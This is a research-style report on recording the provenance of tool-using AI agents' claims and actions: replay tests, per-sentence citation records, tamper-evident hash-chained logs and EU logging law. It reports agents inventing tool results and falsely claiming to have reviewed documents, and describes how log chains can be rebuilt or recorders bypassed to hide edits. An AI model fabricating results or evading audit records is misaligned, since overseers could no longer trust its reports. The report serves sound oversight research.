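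A model can treat the same sentence differently depending on where it appears. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, whose experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, took wrong claims from a model's own thoughts and presented them word for word as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A developer who wants to know whether the supplier's note mattered should therefore leave it in the tool output and change only its content. Replacing it with a harmless note of the same length would also show whether the agent responded to the content or just to the presence of a note.

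For call 4, the developer only needs to see which recipient the model writes. Testing what happens after the email is sent is harder. Nobody can unsend it, so the harness would need a simulated email tool. Shah leaves real tools with lasting effects out of scope for the same reason.

A simulation restored from a saved copy may not behave like the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from the saved copies with a fixed program in place of the agent. The copies behaved differently from the original run at nine points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies of each point always agreed with one another, so comparing copies wouldn't have revealed the problem.

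The saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original run. The mismatches never changed the final result of a task, and the experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors would mislead someone studying an agent. But a developer can check for them by first replaying the unedited history and comparing it with the original run.

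### How many replays?

Testing every possible link soon becomes impractical. A run with 300 calls has 44,850 pairs in which the later call might have depended on the earlier one. Testing each pair with 20 runs of the model would take 897,000 runs, and testing combinations of calls would take more. AttriGuard needs only one extra run per step because it weakens all the tool outputs together, but it can't identify which output was responsible.

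A more practical approach is to test only calls with serious consequences, such as those that send data or money, and to choose what to alter using one of the scores that take less compute. Testing the top three candidates for call 4 would take 80 runs, including 20 with the original input. The real cause may not be among those three, especially if it came much earlier in the run.

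## How is a tool's output tied to the claims and actions that follow?

An agent can cite a tool's output for a claim, the output can support the claim, and the output can have changed what the agent wrote. Any of these can be true without the others. If the freight email had ended with "Source: file F-118", the agent would have cited the file for both figures in the email. The total from call 2 supports "412,300 euros" but not "up 8%", because call 2 added up only one quarter. In the original email, the agent cited nothing, but the total supports the cost just as well.

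The citation and the support don't show whether the total influenced the email. The assistant might have kept 412,300 from an earlier conversation and would have written it no matter what call 2 returned. A developer could run a counterfactual test by changing the total to 312,300 and repeating the last step. If the new email gives 312,300 but still says "up 8%", the total influenced the cost but not the percentage. If the percentage becomes "down 18%", the assistant is comparing the total with a second-quarter figure of about 382,000 that it got somewhere else, and the developer can look for that figure.

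### A record for every sentence

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, call the missing link between tool outputs and claims the provenance gap, and they train a model to fill it as it writes. The model answers questions about images with seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, it also writes a record that contains the tool turn it relies on, an excerpt from that tool's output, and one of three relations:

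- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats information from the excerpt almost unchanged.
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens a longer output without adding anything.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from the excerpt by combining, comparing or calculating.

For the freight email, a record might look roughly like this:

```
{
  "sentence": "Freight cost 412,300 euros in the third quarter,
               up 8% on the previous quarter.",
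  "provenance": [
    { "tool_id": "sum_column_2",
      "source_text": "412,300 euros",
      "relation": "Quotation" }
  ]
}
```

A program checks the format and that every sentence has a record. A judge model then checks that the tool turn exists, that the excerpt comes from its output, and that the relation holds. The record above refers to a real call and an accurate excerpt but should fail on the relation, because the excerpt contains nothing about the 8%. The judge has to detect this, since one record covers the whole sentence.

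Yu and colleagues also use these checks in training, with this reward:

```
reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)
       × (1 if every record is valid, otherwise 0)
       × (1 + 0.5 × cited calls / all calls)
```

The model therefore loses the whole reward if one record is invalid. The last line discourages calls that no sentence cites, which would be a poor fit for the freight request. The agent needed call 1 to find the file and call 3 to find Dana, but only call 2 supports anything in the email, so the fraction would be 1/4.

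To train and test the model, Yu and colleagues built TRACE-BENCH from ToolVQA, a collection of image questions with tool calls and correct answers. A model given the tool calls and the correct answer wrote a short response, with a record for each sentence. A filter discarded responses that contradicted the known answer or had malformed records. It then removed each cited excerpt in turn, and a model evaluated the answer again without it. If the evaluation didn't change, the filter dropped the record. After a final check by a judge model, 14,183 of the 23,655 candidates remained.

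The removal step shows whether an excerpt affects the checking model, which may not be the model that made the original calls. It can also discard accurate records when two tools return the same date.

The table shows the results for one model with 8 billion parameters after different kinds of training:

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls on the test set | Answers with fully valid records |
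|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.94% | 4,949 | Not applicable |
| Tool use with records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, scored 54.43% with tools, but it had no training on this benchmark. The rise from 70.94% to 73.56% is the fairest measure of what the records contributed, because the tool-only model received no reinforcement learning.

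In one example, a user asked when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. The model identified the manufacturer from a description of the image and found the year through a web search. It also ran text recognition, but no sentence cites the result. Yu and colleagues treat that call as redundant, though an uncited output could have influenced the answer, for example by suggesting what to search for. They do acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove the model used the evidence it cites.

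The prompts published with TRACER also number calls in two ways. The model that writes the records counts every call in the run, so the search is `GoogleSearch_3`. In the judge's prompt, the number covers only calls to the same tool, which would make the search `GoogleSearch_1`. A developer can avoid this confusion by citing the identifier that the harness already gives each call.

### Citing a calculation

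A quoted excerpt works well for a stated figure such as "412,300 euros" but badly for a percentage that the agent has to calculate. Law and colleagues' chatbot for website data handles calculated figures better. Its agent analyses the data by adding rows, columns and filters to a reference table. Each cell stores a result and the steps that produced it, and each value in a cell has an identifier. When the agent writes its answer, it wraps every claim in a tag containing the identifiers of the values that support the claim. The tag can include arithmetic. For example, a claim about 31.30% of users cites one value minus another.

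With simplified identifiers, the tags for the freight email would look like this:

```
<cite referenceIds="total_q3">412,300 euros</cite>
<cite referenceIds="total_q3 ÷ total_q2">up 8%</cite>
```

The agent never calculated a second-quarter total, so `total_q2` would refer to nothing and a program could reject the tag. If the value existed, the program could check the division. The software fills in each cell as it runs the analysis, so the steps in the cell are instrumented links. But the agent chooses which cell to cite, so the link from the claim to the cell is only declared.

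In both of Law and colleagues' experiments with citations, code and no explanation, each group of 30 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). These were the average ratings:

| Statements | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: ten correct | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Experiment 2: six correct | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Experiment 2: four wrong | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

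For correct statements, the differences between citations and code could easily be due to chance. For wrong statements the difference was large, but the citation group's interface had already marked each wrong claim in red and shown the value that conflicted with it. An agent that had made the mistake itself wouldn't have marked it. The experiment therefore shows that people accept a clear warning, but not that they can find an error by following a link.

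The comparison with code also somewhat favored citations, since 16 of the 30 people in the code group of experiment 2 were beginners at programming or had never programmed. Making the errors obvious also had the drawback of lowering the chatbot's perceived reliability. The citation group rated its overall reliability at 0.77, while the code group, which saw the same wrong statements, rated it at 1.80.

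### Altering what a tool returns

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent needed its tools. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that crop large pictures to look for small details. They checked the correct answers of two existing agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on one benchmark to see whether any of the crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The crops didn't support the remaining correct answers.

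They then trained their own agent, CodeV, with an extra reward for crops that contained useful evidence. To test whether the agents used their crops, they masked every image that the tools returned, replaced it with noise or another part of the picture, or removed it. CodeV changed between 8.0% and 9.6% of its answers, depending on the alteration, while the other two agents changed between 1.0% and 5.8%. CodeV's later tool calls changed in 24% to 51% of cases, and its reasoning text changed in 79% to 90%.

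Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. That seems to describe fairly how it works through a question, but about nine in ten of its answers stayed the same after it lost every crop. The agent still had the full image, and it often switched to answering directly or reasoning in text. Hou and colleagues also don't report how often the reasoning changes between repeated runs with unaltered images, so some of the changes in wording may be ordinary variation.

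### When agents believe their tools too readily

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the opposite problem. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. They corrupted what each tool returned, for example by replacing Germany's current chancellor with a former one in the search results. The adoption rate is how often the wrong content reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

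| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers.

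The way a result reached the model also mattered. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results when they came from the code executor but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model could call tools, so the label "tool output" may not fully explain the gap.

Agents' answers often left out doubts that appeared in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning available from two Qwen models in the code-executor runs where the models adopted a wrong value. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. But when the 14 models adopted wrong content from the search or the code executor, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning to the user. A record that linked the answer only to the tool's output would omit this conflict. It should also link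 the rejected value to the answer and mark the two as contradictory.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model to verify suspicious results with further calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. This instruction barely affected accuracy when the tools worked. Telling the model to compare results with its own knowledge reduced search adoption further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

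Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%. Extra training helped little. The largest clear improvement was 4.7 percentage points, in a model that also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct. Steering the models' activations could also reduce adoption, but the strongest setting made the models less accurate even when the tool was right.

### How sensitive should an agent be?

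An agent that keeps its answer when a tool's output changes may be ignoring the tool, or it may have better evidence. An agent that changes its answer may be using the tool properly, or it may believe anything the tool returns. A single sensitivity score can't separate these cases, so neither a high nor a low score is good in itself. The freight agent has no other way to know what the invoices add up to, so the total ought to determine the figure in the email. Whether it responds well depends on what the developer changes:

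| Altered output of call 2 | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| 398,000 euros | The email gives 398,000 euros |
| −412,300 euros | The agent checks the file or warns Dana |
| An error because someone has locked the file | The email gives no total |
| 412,300 euros, in a different font | The email stays the same |

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester for London, and compared the run with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This low figure is misleading as a measure of resistance to the error, because the agent ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and about 95% of its answers were wrong with or without the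 change.

### Claims with no call behind them

An agent may report results from a tool that never ran. Gurram tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks and found invented results in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the harness, which accepted a final answer written in the same reply as a tool call and didn't run the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model obtained no tool output. Since a logged request doesn't show that the tool ran, reviewers should also look for a result with the call's identifier.

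*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model made up results without a harness fault of this kind. The agent had to check the available supplies with a verification tool before submitting a disaster relief request, but the researchers had removed that tool. Gemini 3 Flash made no calls at all. It reported 1,200 units of bottled water and 450 emergency medical kits, neither of which matched the simulated data, and gave a submission number that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the tool was missing and offered the user three ways to proceed.

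This kind of invention is easy to spot in a log because the log contains no calls. Another case from Liu and colleagues would be harder to catch. Gemini 3 Flash had to read a student's financial aid application, but the tool for reading applications was missing. The model called a different tool, which only checked whether the student's exemptions were consistent, and then wrote that it had reviewed the application and found no payment schedule. Because this log contains a real call, a reader has to compare the claim with what the tool can return.

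Simple checks can catch some inventions. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for metal 3D printing that, when run without its tools, wrote fake tool calls as text in 80.4% of runs. A guard described in the same paper blocked every answer containing these fake calls but let through most invented answers to more neutral prompts. Checking for unsupported numbers can be unreliable. One of Gurram's checks stopped any answer containing a number that no tool had returned, but it reacted partly to list numbering and parts of dates. Only 24% of the answers it stopped were wrong by the labels for that run, compared with 56% of all answers.

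A tool can make an agent less likely to invent a value by reporting failures clearly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports tests in which a tool ran but returned nothing usable. Whether agents invented a value depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. A one-sentence instruction also cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

Partial results are more dangerous because they look like successful ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), even the model that fabricated least did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. A monitor that compared answers with tool outputs missed most of these fabrications, because the agent had based them on the data it received. If `sum_column` had read only half of F-118 and returned 412,300 with no warning, the figure in the email would match the output and still be wrong. A tool like this should report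 how many rows it read and how many the file contains.

### Later calls, saved notes and other agents

An output may also affect things that never appear in the answer. The result of call 3 determined who received the freight email, although the answer doesn't mention the contact list. A complete record must therefore link outputs to the arguments of later calls as well as to sentences in the answer.

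Errors often persist through this kind of handover. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models got 98% to 99% of the tasks right with correct outputs, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned corrupted results. In Gurram's experiment, 286 tasks went from right to wrong after the first call was altered, and 157 of them stayed wrong because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

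An accurate link between calls can also reveal a mistake. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o looked up some places and passed their postal codes to a distance-measuring tool that needed a different identifier for each place. The values came from the earlier output but from the wrong field, so a useful link has to include the field as well as the call.

Saved notes are harder to trace. If the assistant stores "third-quarter freight was about 410,000 euros", somebody who searches for 412,300 won't find the note, and an agent that reads it next month won't be able to tell that the figure came from F-118. The harness can prevent this by storing the identifier of call 2 with the note, as NeuroTaint does with its source labels.

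When a sub-agent reads a document and returns a five-sentence summary, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the main agent's trace contains the summary but not the original text, so the main agent can't check one against the other. In a test with questions about long documents, the models adopted a false claim from a sub-agent's report 94.7% of the time. The same problem arises when the harness shortens a conversation.

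For a sub-agent's summary, TRACER's approach of giving each sentence its own record would work better than attaching every source to the whole summary. The sub-agent would write each record while it still had the original text, usually with the relation "compression". If every source were attached to the whole summary, a five-sentence summary of 20 outputs would have 100 links between sentences and sources, most of them irrelevant. If another agent then summarised that summary, each new sentence would inherit all 20 sources again.

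### Finding everything that F-118 affected

Forward links become most valuable when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose the finance team discovers that F-118 contains budgeted costs and not paid invoices. By then, the assistant has saved its note, another agent has used the note in a forecast, and a manager has signed a contract based on the forecast. With complete links, the record would contain these paths:

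```
F-118       →  total from call 2
total       →  "412,300 euros" in the email
total       →  saved note: "about 410,000 euros"
saved note  →  freight forecast for next year
forecast    →  contract with a haulage company
```

A program can start at F-118, collect everything it links to, and repeat the search from each new item until it finds nothing more. It would return the total, the sentence in the email, the note, the forecast and the contract. It would leave out the choice of Ruiz, which came from the contact list. It would also leave out the 8%, but only because nobody knows where that figure came from. The agent may have calculated it from the same total, so it needs a separate check.

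The runs that the program returns depend on which links it follows. Suppose 40 later runs had the saved note in their input, but only three used the figure. Following the harness's records of what each model received would return all 40. Following the links from individual claims would return only the three, as long as the agents had declared those links correctly. It makes sense to correct those three immediately and then check the other 37, starting with any that sent money or messages.

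An item on the list may still be correct. If the paid invoices add up to 409,000 euros, the email needs a correction, but "about 410,000" is still accurate, and so is a forecast that relied only on the rounded figure. If they add up to 520,000, the assistant can mark the note as invalid and the other agent can run the forecast again. Software can't redo the contract, so the manager would have to ask the haulage company to renegotiate it.

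## Is the record complete, correct and safe to keep?

There is no agreed way to measure whether a record of an agent's reasons, sources and later uses is complete or correct. It is easier to show that nobody has changed the record since it was written, but this requires someone outside the company to hold a fingerprint of the log. A detailed record also stores private data, and removing that data often removes the evidence.

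### Four proposed measures

Wang and colleagues describe four measures of a record's quality in their survey of provenance in agents. They present these as a research agenda because, in the work they reviewed, none of the four has an agreed definition or an established way to find the correct answers.

| Measure | Question | What a tester needs | Freight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | How much of what happened is in the trace? | A reference harness that records everything | The agent read a stored note before it wrote "up 8%", but the log covers only tool calls |
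| Dependency coverage | How many of the real Trigger and Depend-on links are in the record? | Reruns with each possible cause altered | A record links call 4 to the total but not to the contact list |
| Temporal consistency | Do the times in the record fit together? | Only the record itself | The finance team withdrew F-118 at 09:50, but call 2 used it at 10:02 |
| Provenance accuracy | Are the recorded links the right ones? | A correct graph to compare with | The record names the user's request as the trigger for call 3, but the agent's own plan may have been the trigger |

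Completeness is the hardest to measure by watching an agent at work, because the missing steps left no record. Wang and colleagues suggest test runs in which a reference harness writes an exhaustive trace to compare the record against. A good score on these runs would not guarantee a complete record in a company's own system, which may have a memory store or a sub-agent that the test lacked.

Temporal consistency is the easiest to measure, since a program can count the contradictions. But an entirely made-up log could have no contradictions.

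### Dependency coverage for the freight request

To calculate dependency coverage, we can treat the user's request and the four calls as five items. That gives ten pairs in which the earlier item might have directly affected the later one. Suppose that reruns find an effect in seven of them:

```
request → call 1    "freight"
request → call 2    "third quarter", which became two dates
request → call 3    "Dana"
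request → call 4    the instruction to send the figure
call 1  → call 2    F-118
call 2  → call 4    412,300 euros
call 3  → call 4    Dana Ruiz
```

Dependency coverage is the share of these real links that the record contains. Three simple ways of drawing links would score as follows:

| Method | Links drawn | Real links among them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each call to the item just before it | 4 | 3 | 3/7 = 43% |
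| Link items that share a value | 6 | 6 | 6/7 = 86% |
| Link each call to everything before it | 10 | 7 | 7/7 = 100% |

Value matching misses only the inferred dates. The last method has perfect coverage even though three of its ten links are wrong, so anyone who reports coverage should report precision too.

According to Wang and colleagues, finding the real links takes one replay per candidate. An agent that behaves differently from run to run needs more replays. With 20 runs for each of the ten altered inputs and each of the four original ones, testing this short request would take 280 runs of the model. Even then, the list of links found may be incomplete, because one cause can hide another.

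### One run, several defensible graphs

A deeper problem with provenance accuracy is that careful annotators can draw different graphs of the same run. They may disagree about whether the email is one item or three, or whether a file the agent read but didn't need counts as a dependency. If the agent began by writing a plan to "look up Dana", they may also disagree about whether the plan or the user's request triggered call 3. A test that accepts only one graph therefore partly measures how well a system matches the annotators' habits.

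Wang and colleagues describe three ways to handle this and leave open which is best. One is to accept any graph in a set that the annotators consider consistent with the trace. This is fair to a system that made a reasonable choice, but the set grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no disagreements allow 1,024 graphs. A system that gets one of 300 links wrong also fails as completely as one that gets them all wrong.

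Another is to score each link separately and give more weight to links that more annotators drew. Suppose all five annotators link call 3 to the name "Dana" in the request, three call the request its trigger, and two choose the plan. A system that finds the name and the request as trigger has a weighted recall of:

```
(5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 80%
```

Scoring each link separately can reward a combination of links that nobody would consider correct. A system that listed both triggers would get 100%, although no annotator drew both.

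The remaining option is to keep only the links needed to explain the output when someone replays the run. This removes arguments about redundant links but also discards real causes. In the earlier case, where an old message and a supplier's note were each enough to make the agent choose Ruiz, the smallest graph would keep only one of them. The method has no rule for choosing between them, so it could drop the note, which an investigator who suspected the supplier would want.

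Scoring link by link seems the most practical of these. It shows which kinds of link a system gets wrong, and it allows separate scores for links the harness wrote and links someone inferred. Wang and colleagues want those scores kept separate whichever method is used, because a tester can check the harness's links against the log, but inferred links are judgements. They also want every result to include how much the annotators agreed, since no system can meaningfully score higher than that.

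### What the benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole chain. That chain runs from evidence and tool outputs, through memory and claims, to the final answer, its effects on the outside world and any repair. Most entries cover one part. Citation benchmarks label whether a source supports a claim, security benchmarks label whether untrusted data influenced a call, and debugging benchmarks label the step that caused a failure.

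They sorted the entries into six families. No benchmark in any family releases labels for three or more of their nine relations, and none scores whether an agent can use its record to repair a mistake. They argue that more tasks of the usual kind wouldn't change this, because the shortage is of labelled links and of runs that other people can replay.

The catalogue isn't exhaustive. The team built it by following citations from 15 starting works, and rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater. It omits the 1,396 questions about agents' actions described earlier, but each of those has only one labelled source, so they don't provide a full graph either.

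### Do these records help anyone?

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Zorz (2026) calculates in *Halo-record* that reading them at one a minute would take twelve days without a break. There is little evidence that a searchable record helps in such a case, although it ought to.

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) sets out to compare provenance queries with text logs. Its coding agent stores each run as a graph, which a developer can query to find out why something happened, why the agent couldn't do something, or what a change affected. For example, if a rule blocks a command, the graph stores the reason "policy: no network commands" with the rule's identifier. Ordinary code makes that decision, so the stored reason is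 more trustworthy than a model's explanation of its own actions.

So far, Aryan and Ekaputra have measured only whether the system runs and how fast. The agent repaired a small Python project in all 15 runs, with a median time of about four to five and a half seconds depending on its settings. Median query times ranged from 13 to 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra haven't yet checked the answers to their queries against labelled runs. They plan to compare the explanations with text logs by having developers debug some runs with each, then measuring how long the developers take and whether they find the right cause.

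Such a check might expose a weakness in their "why" query, which links each action to the one just before it and presents the result as a causal chain. In the freight request, the query would find three of the seven real links and wrongly connect the total to the search for Dana.

Other studies have tested people, though with different kinds of record. In *AgentStepper* (2026), 6 of 10 participants with an interactive debugger found the bug in an agent's program, compared with 2 of 12 in the control group. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Part of the advantage came from the debugger's record of the agent's intermediate code changes, which were hard to find in the logs.

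*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding agents' traces. Participants answered 95% of questions about ten real runs correctly with the display and 76% with the coding tool's own logs. *Insights Generator* (2026) had experienced developers improve agents using reports that summarised problems across many traces. In one experiment, their agents scored 14.2 percentage points higher than agents improved with a rival system's report. But the two experiments had only six and eight people per group, and everyone in a group read the same report, so one unusually good report could explain the result.

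These studies suggest that developers benefit when somebody organises a trace for them. They don't separately measure the value of recording the reason for a call or the source of an argument. The experiments on claims about website visits came closer, but they measured readers' trust in a chatbot's answers.

The evidence about auditors is weaker still. For *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in simulated logs and compared ways of searching them. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while a search of structured fields returned only the right one. This would save an auditor time, but no auditor took part. They also chose the questions themselves and compared their system with plain logs rather than a mature audit tool. No one has yet tested whether an auditor with a better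 record would reach a better decision.

### A chain of three records

An auditor also needs to know that the company hasn't edited the log. Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record, which Zorz covered in August 2026, addresses this with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some content, and even a small change to the content produces a different one. Each record in the chain includes the hash of the record before it:

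```
own hash = SHA-256(content of this record, previous hash)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. According to the documentation for *halo-record*, the first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. For the last three calls of the freight request, with invented hashes cut to four characters, the chain might look like this:

```
Record  Content                                   Previous  Own
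1       sum_column: 412,300 euros                 0000      7c1e
2       find_contact: Dana Ruiz; Dana Okoye       7c1e      b804
3       send_email: to Dana Ruiz                  b804      53fa
```

Suppose someone deletes "Dana Okoye" from record 2 to hide that there were two candidates. The hash of record 2 is no longer `b804`, and a program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. If the forger replaces `b804` with the new hash, record 3 still contains the old one. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

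But the forger can also recalculate record 3, after which the whole chain is consistent again. If the company that runs the agent holds the only copy of the log, it can edit a record and rebuild the chain, so the halo-record documentation is wrong to say that a chain proves nobody edited the log even in that case. Readers of brian_kuan's launch post, *Show HN*, raised this objection, and Kuan agreed that the protection depends on regularly publishing checkpoints.

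### What an outside witness adds

A checkpoint needs only the number of records and the latest hash. If the customer had stored "3 records, `53fa`" after the email, any later change to those three records would produce a different final hash, and the company couldn't hide the change by rebuilding the chain. The customer wouldn't need to see the records until there was a dispute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds by editing or deleting records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it in the last record, since no later record held its hash. Storing a hash for each batch of records exposed that change too. The chain also couldn't reveal that a company had prepared two internally consistent versions of the log for different readers. Detecting this needed a comparison of both versions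 with hashes published outside the company, in this case on a public blockchain.

No witness can detect a step that the harness never recorded. A witness can detect only the removal of records that an earlier checkpoint covered, so the halo-record documentation is too generous in presenting it as a way to prove completeness. If the agent sent a second email through a route that bypassed the recorder, the chain and the checkpoint would both look intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness.

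They suggest attestation as a partial remedy. The program that passes on the agent's tool calls would run in protected hardware, which would sign a statement identifying the exact software. An outsider could then check that the program was the published version with the recorder switched on. They haven't built this, and an agent might still reach the outside world by a route the hardware doesn't cover.

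None of these methods can show that a stated reason is true. If record 3 also contained the sentence about the "usual contact", they would show only that nobody had changed the sentence since it was recorded. Wang and colleagues make the same point about inferred links, which can be wrong even in an unaltered trace.

A protected log may not contain the reason. Bindschaedler and colleagues include an "intent" field, but it holds only the tool and arguments that the model proposed. They leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may be private, and providers may forbid customers from logging it. The halo-record package stores arguments only as hashes and redacted summaries, so a reason written into a tool's arguments would presumably be stored that way too.

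### The cost of keeping enough

Protecting a log against changes takes little time or storage. With every layer switched on, the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimate that publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one.

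The model's inputs take up far more space, because each one repeats the conversation so far. Suppose an agent makes 300 calls and each adds 4 kilobytes to the conversation. Storing the full input at every step would take:

```
4 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 300) = 180,600 KB, or about 181 MB
```

Storing only what each step added would take 1.2 MB and preserve the same information, as long as the harness also saves the full new version whenever it shortens the conversation.

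### Private data in the record

The larger problem with a full record is that it can expose sensitive information. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can contain passwords, confidential documents and stored memories as well as users' personal data. A reason field can make this worse by copying private facts into the log. For example, the assistant might write, "Dana Okoye is on sick leave, so I'll send it to Dana Ruiz." That reason is useful, but it puts health information into the log of a freight request.

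Redaction may miss a sentence about sick leave. Zorz reports that halo-record looks for patterns that match common formats for secrets and personal data, and such a sentence has no such format. But if a stricter program replaced both contacts' names with "[name]", the log would no longer show that the agent had chosen between two people. Consistent labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" would preserve the choice, though someone would need the real names to decide whether it was the right one.

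Replacing values with hashes also gives only limited protection. Unless the hash includes a secret, anyone with a staff list can hash every name on it and look for a match. A developer also can't rerun call 4 from a hashed contact list, because the model needs the names.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. This limits disclosure only while the company can choose which keys to hand over. The keys for a batch of events all come from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could decrypt the whole batch.

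Deleting old data is also difficult because removing a record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by storing the sensitive content in encrypted form and calculating each record's hash from a fingerprint of it. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the record, so the chain still passes verification. An auditor could then prove that the agent sent an email at 10:02 but could no longer read the email. Bindschaedler and colleagues have a similar method and say that whether it satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the circumstances.

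A short retention period can therefore erase the record before someone needs it. If the company erases the contents of its logs after six months, and the finance team discovers after eight that F-118 was a budget, nobody can trace which forecasts used the total. A company could keep the links for longer than the text. Tracing F-118 to the forecast requires only identifiers, which reveal much less than the email or the reason, though they can still show who was working on what.

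### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help its provider and the organisations using it monitor how it works. An assistant that emails freight costs probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants normally would.

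Article 12 doesn't mention reasons, argument sources or the later use of an output. Its only detailed list of what to log is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

Article 12 requires systems to record events, but it doesn't require a model to explain itself. The four rows of the freight table might well satisfy this duty for a similar high-risk system. However, the article also requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that an agent's logs must show where important arguments came from.

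Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

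The same regulation comes closer to requiring reasons in its rules on investigations. The Commission's AI Office may order a company whose AI system it supervises to provide explanations relating to that system and to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order would preserve an existing log, but it couldn't recover the model's input before call 4 if the harness had never saved it.
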